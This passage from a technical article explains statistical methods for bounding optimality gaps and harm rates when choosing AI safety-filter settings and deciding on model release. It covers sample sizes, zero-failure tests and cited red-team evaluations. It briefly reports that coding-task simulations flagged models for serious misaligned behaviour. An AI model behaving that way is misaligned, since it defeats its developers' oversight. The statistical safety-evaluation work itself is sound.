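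Bayraksan and Morton illustrate this with a choice of $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ that should minimize the expected value of $\xi x$, where $\xi$ is normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The best choice is $-1$, and the candidate $x = 1$ has a gap of 0.2. In a sample of 50, the average of $\xi$ is negative 24% of the time. Whenever this happens, $x = 1$ appears optimal and the upper limit on the gap is zero, so coverage cannot exceed 76%, although the stated level is 90%. With a single sample of 100, coverage can be at most 84%. Splitting those 100 values into two samples of 50 raises the maximum to 94%, because the upper limit is then zero only if the average is negative in both samples.

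The same thing happened in a more realistic problem about electricity generation. The candidate plan cost 448.46 on average, compared with 447.32 for the best plan. When the researchers solved the problem on 10,000 samples of 500 scenarios each, the candidate came out best in 43.9% of them and a nearly equivalent plan in another 4.4%. The single replication procedure had 50.4% coverage at this sample size, about what we would expect if it failed whenever either plan came out best. Coverage was 86.4% with the averaged two-replication procedure and 100% with 30 batches.

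These failures would have mattered little, because the candidate plan cost only 0.25% more than the best one. A sample can easily misrank plans that are nearly tied, but those mistakes matter least. In the filter example, by the calculation in the previous section, a setting with a gap of 0.02 has at most a 1.5% chance of matching or beating the best setting on 1,000 fresh prompts. A limit of zero is therefore unlikely when the gap exceeds the tolerance, as long as the variance of the loss difference is at most 0.05.

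Rare, severe harm is different. Suppose the developer must choose between a lax and a strict setting. On 1% of requests, the strict setting refuses something legitimate that the lax one answers, which adds $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ to its expected loss. On one request in 20,000, the lax setting gives weapon instructions that the strict one blocks. If the developer counts each such answer as 1,000 ordinary harmful answers, this adds $1{,}000 / 20{,}000 = 0.05$ to the lax setting's expected loss, so its optimality gap is $0.05 - 0.002 = 0.048$.

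With 2,000 prompts for choosing and 2,000 fresh ones for checking, there is an 82% chance that neither sample contains such a request. The lax setting then almost certainly scores best on both, and the upper limit on its gap is zero. Thirty fresh batches of 500 would still have a 47% chance of containing no such request, and in that case the limit would again be zero. Using many batches accounts for variation between samples, but a harm that appears in none of them causes no variation. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on how often unseen harm could occur.

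### When judged answers are the main expense

The single replication procedure was designed to save computing time. In many stochastic optimization problems, finding the best decision for a single batch may take hours, and using 30 batches requires solving 30 such problems.

For an AI developer, finding the lowest of 20 averages is quick, and the judged answers are the main expense. The 30 batches of 500 use 15,000 judged answers, more than six times the 2,247 that the advance formula requires for choosing a setting. Dividing the answers into batches also increases the average overstatement. In the example of the two tied settings, it is 0.0036 with batches of 500, but would be about 0.0007 if the developer treated all 15,000 prompts as one sample.

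With only 20 settings, the developer can compare the candidate with each of the others directly. Statisticians call this approach multiple comparisons with the best. For each setting $x$, let $\bar Y(x)$ be the candidate's average extra loss over $x$ on the fresh prompts and $s(x)$ the standard deviation of that extra loss. The upper limit on the gap is the largest of the separate limits, or zero if they are all negative:

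$$\max_{x \in X}\left(\bar Y(x) + z_\alpha \frac{s(x)}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The developer doesn't know which setting is best, but the largest limit is at least as high as the limit for that one. If the limit for the best setting is valid 95% of the time, so is the largest. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for making 19 comparisons.

The result can differ from the single replication procedure's. Suppose that on 2,000 prompts the candidate's extra loss over setting A averages 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while its extra loss over setting B averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If A has the lowest average loss, the single replication procedure uses only A and gives an upper limit of 0.0048. The limit for B is 0.0091, because the comparison with B is much less precise. Taking the largest limit allows for the possibility that B is the best setting. It also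 prevents most zero limits, since a candidate that has the lowest average loss on the fresh prompts is still compared with settings that came close. It does not help with the weapon instructions, where the sample contains no evidence that the strict setting might be better.

This method can also use the same prompts for choosing and checking. The candidate is then whichever setting won, so the limit has to hold for any of the 19 settings that might have beaten the best one by luck. Giving each of those comparisons an error probability of $0.05/19$ is enough, and it raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.79. The winner has no average extra loss over any other setting. If it differs from each of them on at most 5% of the sampled prompts, its upper limit with 2,247 prompts is therefore at most

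$$2.79 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{2{,}247}} \approx 0.0132.$$

A developer who collects enough prompts to guarantee a tolerance of 0.02 can then report a tighter limit from the same sample. The tighter limit relies on a normal approximation, which is least accurate when two settings differ on only a few prompts.

Bagging is another way to get more from a small sample. The term is short for "bootstrap aggregating", which means averaging a result over many random resamples of the same data. In the version of Lam and Qian (2018), in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*, the developer would draw $k$ of the $N$ fresh prompts at random, compute the estimated gap on those $k$, and repeat this many times. The average of the results, $\bar D_{\text{bag}}$, takes the place of the average over separate batches. For resamples that contain no prompt twice, the upper limit is

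$$\bar D_{\text{bag}} + z_\alpha \frac{N}{N-k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the covariance, across resamples, between the estimated gap and whether prompt $i$ is in the resample. A prompt has a large $C_i$ if the estimated gap changes a lot when that prompt is included.

With separate batches, making each batch larger reduces the overstatement but leaves fewer batches, which makes the sampling error harder to estimate. Resamples can overlap, which largely removes this trade-off. Lam and Qian compared the methods on two problems with 36 fresh data points each. One was to choose among ten items with random losses, and the other to set a single number between $-1$ and $1$. Each cell below gives the coverage, which should be 95%, and the average upper limit.

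| Method | Choosing items | Setting one number |
|---|---|---|
| Single replication | 86.1%, 0.93 | 79.5%, 0.80 |
| 4 batches of 9 | 99.3%, 1.88 | 97.8%, 1.29 |
| 2 batches of 18 | 96.7%, 2.46 | 90.8%, 2.09 |
| Bagging, $k = 18$ | 99.4%, 1.17 | 98.1%, 0.93 |
| Bagging, $k = 30$ | 94.0%, 0.97 | 92.1%, 0.87 |

Bagging with $k = 18$ had higher coverage than two batches of the same size, and its average limit was less than half as high. The single replication procedure had low coverage in the second problem because the fresh data often selected the same wrong number, which again made the limit zero. Lam and Qian attribute the low coverage in the first problem to the whole-number choices, for which they consider the procedure unjustified. But Bayraksan and Morton's theorem covers finite sets of options, since every function on a finite set is continuous. The theorem describes large samples, so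 it does not guarantee coverage with only 36 points.

Bagging can still give a limit far above the true gap when the sample is small. In the second problem, the candidate was usually $-1$, which has a true gap of 0.1, and the average limit with $k = 18$ was about nine times that. The method also needs a lot of computation. Lam and Qian used about $5Nk$ resamples, which would be ten million for 2,000 prompts and $k = 1{,}000$. For a filter, this is only arithmetic on answers the developer has already judged. But with as few as 20 settings, comparing the candidate with each of the others is simpler and needs no resampling, so bagging is more useful when there are too many options to compare one by one.

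Some ways of reusing data do not lower the limit. In *Overlapping Batches for the Assessment of Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan let neighbouring batches share some of their scenarios. This reduced the variance of the variance estimate by up to a third but left the overstatement and the coverage unchanged. In a knapsack problem with 10 projects, taken from the 2002 paper by Kleywegt, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello, coverage was above 99% at a stated level of 90%, with or without overlap, because the overstatement was much larger than the sampling error.

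A developer choosing among models rather than filter settings has to run and judge each model separately. For this case, Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan describe methods that divide a fixed testing budget among the options to maximize the chance of selecting the best one. These methods don't help with the filter, because every judged answer already counts for all 20 settings.

### Testing until the gap is small

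If the upper limit is still above the tolerance, the natural next step is to collect more prompts and check again. Repeating this with an ordinary 95% limit until the candidate passes is unsafe, because each check gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck.

Sequential sampling procedures allow for the repeated checks. In the one that Bayraksan and Morton describe in their tutorial, each round $k$ has a candidate, which may differ from the previous one, and a sample of $n_k$ scenarios for assessing it. Let $D_k$ be the estimated gap and $s_k$ the standard deviation of the loss difference. Testing stops in the first round $T$ in which

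$$D_k \le h' s_k + \varepsilon',$$

and the developer then reports an upper limit of $h s_T + \varepsilon''$ on the gap. The constant $h$ is larger than $h'$, and $\varepsilon''$ is larger than $\varepsilon'$, so the reported limit is higher than the threshold for stopping. This margin compensates for having stopped at a favourable moment. The terms $\varepsilon'$ and $\varepsilon''$ are tiny, around one in a million. The sample must also grow from round to round, according to

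$$n_k \ge \frac{b + 2q\ln^2 k}{(h-h')^2},$$

where $q$ is a positive number that the analyst chooses to keep the total sample small, and $b$ is a constant that depends on $q$ and $\alpha$. A narrower margin between $h$ and $h'$ requires a larger sample from the start. After that the required size grows slowly, since it depends on the square of the logarithm of the round number.

The procedure is certain to stop eventually if the method for generating candidates at some point produces one arbitrarily close to optimal and the estimated gap converges to the true gap. A developer who keeps rechecking the same bad setting may therefore never finish. The coverage guarantee also requires that the estimated gap not be too low on average, that its average become approximately normal in large samples, and that extreme losses be sufficiently rare. If only the variance is finite, the sample size has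 to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan also specify that the scenarios used to assess a candidate must be independent of those used to select it.

Even then, the guarantee holds only asymptotically, as $h$ approaches $h'$ and the samples become large, whereas some methods for adaptive testing have guarantees that hold at any sample size. The zero-limit failure can also end the procedure too early. If the first assessment sample selects the candidate again, $D_1$ and $s_1$ are both zero, so testing stops at once with a reported limit of about one in a million.

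In each round, the procedure can either replace the old scenarios or add new ones to them. Bayraksan and Morton suggest replacing them all occasionally, for instance every 25 rounds, so that one unlucky sample doesn't influence the whole run. This is reasonable when a computer generates the scenarios, but a developer who pays for each judged answer has a strong reason to keep every answer.

Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan also describe a rule by Bayraksan and Pierre-Louis that uses a fixed tolerance. Testing stops when

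$$D_k + z_\alpha\frac{s_k}{\sqrt{n_k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}} \le \varepsilon.$$

The last term on the left is a safety margin that doesn't depend on the data. With a tolerance of 0.02, it prevents the developer from stopping before 2,500 prompts, even if the estimated gap and standard deviation are both zero. If the variance is 0.05 and the candidate's estimated gap is zero, the rule requires about 4,700 prompts, roughly twice as many as the advance formula. Sequential testing with this margin therefore saves no prompts in the filter example. It is more useful when the developer can't put an upper bound on the variance before testing, and so can't calculate the number of prompts in advance.

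## Releasing a model after a test with no failures

After choosing a filter setting, the developer has to decide whether to release the model or delay it for more safety work. A common reason for releasing is that testers sent the model many harmful requests and got no harmful answers. The rarer the harm, the more requests it takes for this to be strong evidence. About 300 requests with no harmful answers are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

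### What a clean test rules out

Let $p$ be the harm rate, the probability that a request ends in a harmful answer under the chosen scoring rule. If the prompts are independent, the model passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A model with a harm rate of 1% therefore has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 prompts. To keep this chance at or below $\alpha$, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}.$$

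With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after $n$ tests with no failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 JAMA article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

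For the lax filter setting that occasionally gave weapon instructions, a test of 2,000 prompts that produced none would put an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of this harm. If each such answer counts as 1,000 ordinary harmful ones, the harm could still add as much as 1.5 to the expected loss, compared with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering that maximum from 1.5 to 0.02 would take about 150,000 prompts with no weapon instructions in the answers.

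### The same scaling from the SAA bound

The decision set has two options, release and delay. Suppose that after release, each request that leads to harm causes a loss $C$, and that delay causes a small loss $d$ per request because users go without the model. Release is better if the harm rate is below the break-even rate $d/C$. SAA compares the observed failure rate with this break-even rate, so it selects release after any test with no failures, even a test of one prompt. The developer can therefore guard against a lucky result only by testing enough prompts.

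Suppose the model's harm rate is above the break-even rate, so that releasing it would be a mistake, and $d$ is so small that a single failure in the test would be enough for SAA to select delay. SAA then makes the mistake only if the test is clean, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. The large deviations bound used for the filter settings leads to the same figure. Ignoring $d$, the extra loss $Y$ from releasing is $C$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so

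$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-tY}] = 1 - p + p\,e^{-tC}.$$

This falls towards $1-p$ as $t$ grows, and the bound becomes $(1-p)^N$.

The general sample-size formula gives larger numbers that grow at the same rate. The extra loss has mean $pC$ and variance $C^2p(1-p)$. With a tolerance of $pC$, the cost $C$ cancels and the formula becomes

$$N \ge \frac{3(1-p)}{p}\,\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

The formula gives about 1,100 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 110,700 for 0.01%. Both are about 3.7 times the zero-failure numbers, because the formula's constant of 3 is cautious and it allows for two bad options when at most one can be bad.

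If delay causes a larger loss, requiring a test with no failures is stricter than SAA, which can select release after several failures when the break-even rate is $p/2$. The gap between the options is then half as large, so the formula requires four times as many prompts.

### How much a clean test should change the odds

The chance that a model is bad after passing the test depends partly on how likely it was to be bad before the test. So if a bad model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that a model that passes is bad can be higher or lower than 5%.

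Kaur takes this into account by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated harm rate $p_u$. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate $r p_u$, where $r$ is less than 1. Kaur mostly uses $r = 0.5$, because safety reports often claim to have halved a harm rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

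$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r p_u}\right)^n.$$

The odds of an elevated rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a test with no failures on these prompts gives $\Lambda_0 = 0.77$. A developer who initially put the probability of an elevated rate at 50% would then lower it only to 44%.

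Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds for a given testing budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of prompts, a test that uses the whole budget and finds no failures reaches this ceiling, and rescoring the same results cannot exceed it.

How low $\Lambda_0$ has to be depends on the costs. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before the test, that the model has an elevated rate. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most $1/L$. Since those odds are $O_0\Lambda_0$, a clean test justifies release if

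$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start out even, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.01. The last row of the table gives the number of clean prompts needed in this case.

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad model passes at most 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
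| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A test of 100,000 prompts cannot change the odds a hundredfold for harm rates below about 0.009%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. One possibility is a red-teaming method that brings out the harm much more often in unsafe models than in safe ones, although a whole campaign of adaptive prompts then counts as a single trial.

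### When one failure outweighs a clean test

A single failure in $n$ prompts has the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r p_u}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The failure itself multiplies the odds of an elevated rate by $1/r$, and each of the other $n-1$ clean answers lowers them slightly. With 520 prompts and $r = 0.5$, Kaur's figures give these factors:

| Elevated harm rate | Odds after a clean test | Odds after one failure |
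|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

Kaur calculates that a clean test and a single failure change the odds equally when the elevated rate is about $\ln(1/r)/(2n(1-r))$, which is 0.13% here. The failure changes them more at lower rates, and the clean test changes them more at higher rates, which Kaur presents as a point in favour of benchmarks.

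But when the higher of the two harm rates is above about 0.27%, a clean test and a single failure both favor the lower rate. If the choice is between rates of 1% and 0.5%, the developer expects 5.2 or 2.6 failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence for 0.5%. A clean test is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure is for the higher rate only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

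How much a failure changes the odds of the higher rate also depends heavily on $r$. With $r = 0.5$, one failure can at most double them. For a catastrophic harm, the developer might accept a rate of one in a million and worry about one in 10,000. A test of 520 prompts with no failures then lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 5%, while the same test with one failure raises them about 95-fold.

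A failure that testers can reproduce also helps show whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure reports such an output by mistake 1% of the time, a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of 100. A clean test hardly changes these odds, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass too.

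### Two assumed rates and a prior

The sample sizes in Kaur's table depend on inputs that the developer can't get from the test, including the acceptable rate. For an elevated rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.01, the developer needs 915 clean prompts if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, about 510 if it is 0.1%, and about 4,560 if it is 0.9%.

The starting odds matter even more. A developer who thinks the model has a 10% chance of an elevated rate, rather than 50%, needs 478 clean prompts instead of 915. If the odds are 1 to 100, the threshold is 1 and the developer can release the model without testing it. Since developers have an interest in releasing their models, their estimate of these odds is a weak basis for the decision.

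Under Kaur's rule, treating an unsafe release as 10,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, only doubles the number of prompts, from 915 to 1,829. Kaur keeps the two harm rates fixed, so a more severe harm only requires the developer to be more certain. In the SAA version, making the harm 100 times as bad divides the break-even rate by 100, and testing then takes about 100 times as many prompts. A developer who uses Kaur's rule should therefore also lower both harm rates when the harm is more severe.

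A more practical problem is that acceptable models would almost never pass. A model with the acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of answering 915 prompts without a failure. The larger tests in the last row of the table have the same problem. A clean result on 915 prompts is enough to justify release, but a developer who required one would delay nearly every acceptable model too.

Running more prompts and allowing some failures solves this. With 5,000 prompts, a result of up to 29 failures still lowers the odds by a factor of 100. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% then passes about 82% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% passes about 0.09% of the time.

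### A Bayesian rule for landing controllers

A developer can also spread the prior over all possible success rates instead of choosing two. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) does this for software that lands a simulated aircraft. A landing counts as safe only if it meets every condition on position, speed, pitch and contact with the ground. Under the prior, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, the success rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$, from which a computer can calculate the probability that the true rate is at least 95%.

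The researchers approve a controller when this probability reaches 0.95 and reject it when the probability falls to 0.05. Otherwise they run another landing. They make no decision before the 30th landing and stop at the 100th.

They applied the rule to 12 controllers, ten saved at successive stages of training with one algorithm and two trained with another. One controller landed safely 95.7% of the time, above the required 95%, but its approval probability was only 0.57, so the rule had not reached a decision after 100 landings. A controller with a 99% success rate had an approval probability of 0.96 and passed. The rule rejected nine of the others, all within 32 landings.

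When no test fails, this method gives almost the same answer as the zero-failure bound. With the uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate exceeds $p$ after $n$ clean landings is $(1-p)^{n+1}$. Approval therefore requires 58 clean landings, compared with 59 under the zero-failure bound. If one landing fails, approval requires 92 landings in total.

The uniform prior is much more pessimistic than Kaur's even odds. Before any test, it gives a 95% probability that the controller fails more than 5% of the time. For a chatbot, it would give a 99.99% probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.01%. This is a cautious starting point, but few developers would agree that it describes what they know.

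Checking after every landing also weakens the rule's guarantee for any particular controller. A controller with a true success rate just under 95% has about an 8% chance of approval within 100 landings, because it can pass at either landing 58 or landing 92. A controller with a true rate of 99% has a 79% chance. Jiang and Yang leave a systematic study of these error rates to future work, along with the cost of rejecting a good controller.

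### When another test is worth its cost

Neither the zero-failure bound nor the landing rule accounts for the cost of testing. Decision analysts compare that cost with the value of information, which is the amount a test is expected to save by improving the decision. Testing should stop when further tests would cost more than they are expected to save.

In Kaur's case, the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with even odds. An unnecessary delay counts as a loss of 1 and an unsafe release as a loss of 100. Without a test, the developer should delay, and the expected loss is 0.5 because there is a 50% chance that the delay is unnecessary. Even a perfect test could therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 0.5.

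| Prompts | Failures allowed | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 915 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| 5,000 | 29 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 0.49 |

The test of 915 prompts is nearly worthless because the model will almost certainly fail it, and even if the model passes, releasing it is barely better than delaying. Measured in units of the cost of one delay, the first 5,000 prompts save 0.37 and the next 5,000 save another 0.12. Any further testing can save at most 0.014. If 100,000 judged prompts cost as much as one delay, each batch of 5,000 costs 0.05, so only the first two batches are worth running.

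The results of the first batch can change this plan. After 20 failures in 5,000 prompts, the developer should release the model, because the evidence for the lower harm rate is so strong that more testing could save only about 0.001. After 32 failures, the lower rate is still about 95% likely, but the remaining risk is too high for release. Delaying release is probably unnecessary, though, and further testing could save up to 0.95.

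These figures depend on the assumed harm rates, costs and starting odds. They include only the benefit to the release decision, although a test that finds failures also shows the developer what to fix.

### The size of current tests

Kaur compares these requirements with eight published test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. The calculation uses only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 harmful requests, 73% of the time and a test of 2,100 prompts 12% of the time.

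Comparing two models takes more prompts. In Kaur's simulations, each suite would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between 15% and 59% of the time, depending on the suite. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 3,679 prompts per model if each model gets separate prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, and the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails, about 1,230 prompts are enough.

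The audit provides little evidence about the quality of the suites. The smallest one, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Even a large suite of harmful requests would not measure the harm rate in real use unless its prompts resembled real requests.

AI companies often leave the number of prompts out of their reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them (±0.73 percentage points) without a system prompt, and to 99.53% (±0.08 points) with the instructions used on the claude.ai website. The card gives no prompt count for either result. If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent prompts, the first implies about 3,600 prompts and the second about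 28,000, so a reader can't reliably work out the number from the margin.

The failure rate in the first case was over 5%, so a test with no failures is not a realistic standard for such a broad set of requests. Anthropic explains that it grades strictly on purpose, and that many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. A different scoring rule would produce a different harm rate from the same answers.

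Some narrower tests do produce no failures, or almost none, and the usual error margins work badly there. The card lists several earlier Claude models as 100% harmless on child-safety requests, with no margin. The usual formula gives a margin of zero when there are no failures, but the rule of three would give a proper upper limit on the failure rate if the number of prompts were known. Fable 5.1 scores 99.90% with a margin of 0.15 points, so its interval extends above 100%, which an exact binomial interval would avoid.

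The same card does give counts for some outside tests of cybersecurity safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran an automated attacker that got no useful information from 100 harmful queries, which limits the success rate to about 3%. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything an attacker could use as a weapon. If these prompts were independent, the limit would be about 0.045%, which would rule out a harm rate of 0.1% but not 0.01%.

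OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but its text does not give the number of prompts. In a separate announcement, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts came from attacks on earlier models, and OpenAI warns that results on them do not represent ordinary traffic. It also states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

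One of OpenAI's comparisons is much larger, a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same calculation as in Kaur's audit, detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000 independent tasks per model, so a simulation of this size can measure differences that the published suites would miss.

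If developers reported the number of prompts, readers still wouldn't know what result would have stopped the release. Kaur recommends that developers publish the threshold $\tau$ with the loss ratio and starting odds used to set it, and that they register their decision criteria in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the biology tests for Anthropic's next model. He agrees with the company that the model did not reach the higher risk threshold, but asks what number would have triggered it.

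## Setting a filter under a fixed limit on harm

The filter example weights one harmful answer the same as five wrongful refusals, so a setting can offset harmful answers by refusing fewer legitimate requests. A developer may instead want a fixed limit on harm, such as "choose the most helpful setting whose harm rate is at most 1%".

Under such a rule, the optimality gap alone is misleading. Suppose setting A gives harmful answers to 0.8% of requests and wrongly refuses 8%, while setting B gives harmful answers to 1.2% and wrongly refuses 5%. With the earlier weights, A has an expected loss of $0.008 + 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.024$ and B has 0.022. With enough prompts, SAA would select B, which breaks the limit. The problem is worse if the loss counts only refusals, because B's gap relative to A, if A is the best permitted setting, is then minus 3 percentage points, which is within any tolerance.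 The developer therefore needs a separate guarantee for the harm rate.

### A sample limit below the true one

A chance constraint is a requirement that an unwanted event have at most a given probability. Let $p(x)$ be the harm rate of setting $x$, $p_{\max}$ the limit, and $f(x)$ the share of requests that the setting wrongly refuses. The developer's problem is then

$$\min_{x \in X} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x) \le p_{\max}.$$

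Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, study the effect of replacing the true distribution with a sample. The sample version replaces $p(x)$ with the share of harmful answers among $N$ prompts, and $p_{\max}$ with a sample limit $a$. This is a variant of SAA with the sample average in the constraint. In their problems $f$ is known, whereas a developer also has to estimate how often each setting refuses legitimate requests.

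Using the same limit for the sample as for the true harm rate is unsafe. In a test of 300 prompts, setting B has a 51% chance of giving at most three harmful answers and so meeting the 1% limit. A larger sample would rule out B, but a setting with a harm rate just above 1% would still pass about half the time. The rule also tends to select such settings when they pass, because they are often more helpful than the permitted ones.

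If $a$ is lower than $p_{\max}$, the chance that a bad setting passes falls exponentially with the number of prompts. For a finite set of options, Luedtke and Ahmed combine Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound:

$$P(\text{some setting that passes breaks the limit}) \le |X|\, e^{-2N(p_{\max}-a)^2}.$$

For 20 settings, a true limit of 1%, a sample limit of 0.5% and an error probability of 0.05, this requires 119,830 prompts. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of up to 0.25, while an event with a probability of 1% has a variance of only 0.0099. A sharper form of the inequality replaces the exponent $2(p_{\max}-a)^2$ with

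$$a\ln\frac{a}{p_{\max}} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p_{\max}},$$

and 3,874 prompts are then enough.

With a sample limit of zero, a setting that breaks the limit passes with a probability below $(1-p_{\max})^N$, and the developer needs only 597 prompts. But many good settings would then fail:

| Sample limit | Prompts | Passes if harm rate is 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers | 597 | 55% | 17% | 5% |
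| 0.5% (up to 19) | 3,874 | over 99% | 98% | 53% |

The larger sample can also show how much helpfulness is lost under the stricter limit. A setting with a harm rate of 1% or less has about a 97% chance of giving at most 50 harmful answers to 3,874 prompts, so the most helpful permitted setting is very likely to be among the settings with up to 50. If the chosen setting wrongly refuses 8% of requests and the most helpful setting in that group refuses 7%, the stricter sample limit has raised the rate of wrong refusals by at most about one percentage point, apart from sampling error in the refusal rates.

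Luedtke and Ahmed consider the sample sizes they calculate in advance too conservative for most computations. They suggest selecting a candidate on a smaller sample and then checking it on a large fresh one. To pass, a single candidate needs only 299 fresh prompts with no harmful answers. But if it fails and the developer tries another, the chances of wrongly passing a bad candidate add up again.

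### One threshold and 299 prompts

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control engineering, also uses a sample limit of zero. It selects the best option that satisfies the constraint in every sampled scenario. Unlike the bound for a finite set, it covers settings on a continuous scale.

Suppose the filter gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any request that scores at or above a threshold $t$. For each scenario, let $S$ be the request's score if the model's answer would be harmful, and infinity if it would be harmless. The harm rate at threshold $t$ is then $P(S<t)$. The developer sets the threshold at the lowest $S$ in the sample, which is the highest threshold at which the filter refuses every sampled request that would get a harmful answer.

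The proof uses order statistics, the values of a sample sorted from lowest to highest. Let $t^*$ be the highest threshold with a harm rate of at most 1%. The chosen threshold can exceed $t^*$ only if none of the $N$ scenarios has an $S$ at or below $t^*$. Each scenario has at least a 1% chance of falling in that range, so

$$P(\text{harm rate above } 1\%) \le 0.99^N,$$

which is 0.0495 for $N = 299$. This holds even if the score is bad at recognizing harm, although the developer may then end up with a threshold that refuses nearly everything.

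Choosing among infinitely many thresholds takes fewer prompts than choosing among 20 separate settings, because raising a threshold never blocks a request that the filter previously let through. If a threshold well above $t^*$ lets through no sampled harm, neither does one just above $t^*$. The developer therefore has to guard only against a sample in which a threshold just above $t^*$ lets through no harm, and no union bound is necessary.

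The developer needs more prompts to tolerate some harmful answers in the sample. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the developer to discard some sampled constraints to get a better solution. For a single threshold, letting one sampled harmful answer through raises the number of prompts needed from 299 to 473, and letting two through raises it to 628.

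Additional adjustable parameters have a similar effect. With $d$ parameters, up to $d$ scenarios can determine the solution, and the condition on $N$ becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,p_{\max}^{\,i}\,(1-p_{\max})^{N-i} \le \alpha.$$

| Adjustable parameters | Prompts for 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 2 | 473 |
| 5 | 913 |
| 10 | 1,568 |

An older bound by Calafiore and Campi, which Luedtke and Ahmed quote, gives 1,661 prompts for just one parameter.

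The formula for several parameters requires a convex problem, in which any blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. Five thresholds for five kinds of harm meet this condition if no threshold can stop a harmful request of another kind. If two thresholds can each stop the same request, one acceptable choice may rely on the first and another on the second, and a choice halfway between them might let the request through. The finite-set bound does not require convexity. If each of the five thresholds has 100 possible values, there are 10 billion combinations, and 2,590 prompts are enough.

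*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applies the scenario approach to systems that random disturbances could push into an unsafe state. The parameters are the coefficients of a function that marks out a safe region, and the function must satisfy its safety condition for every sampled disturbance.

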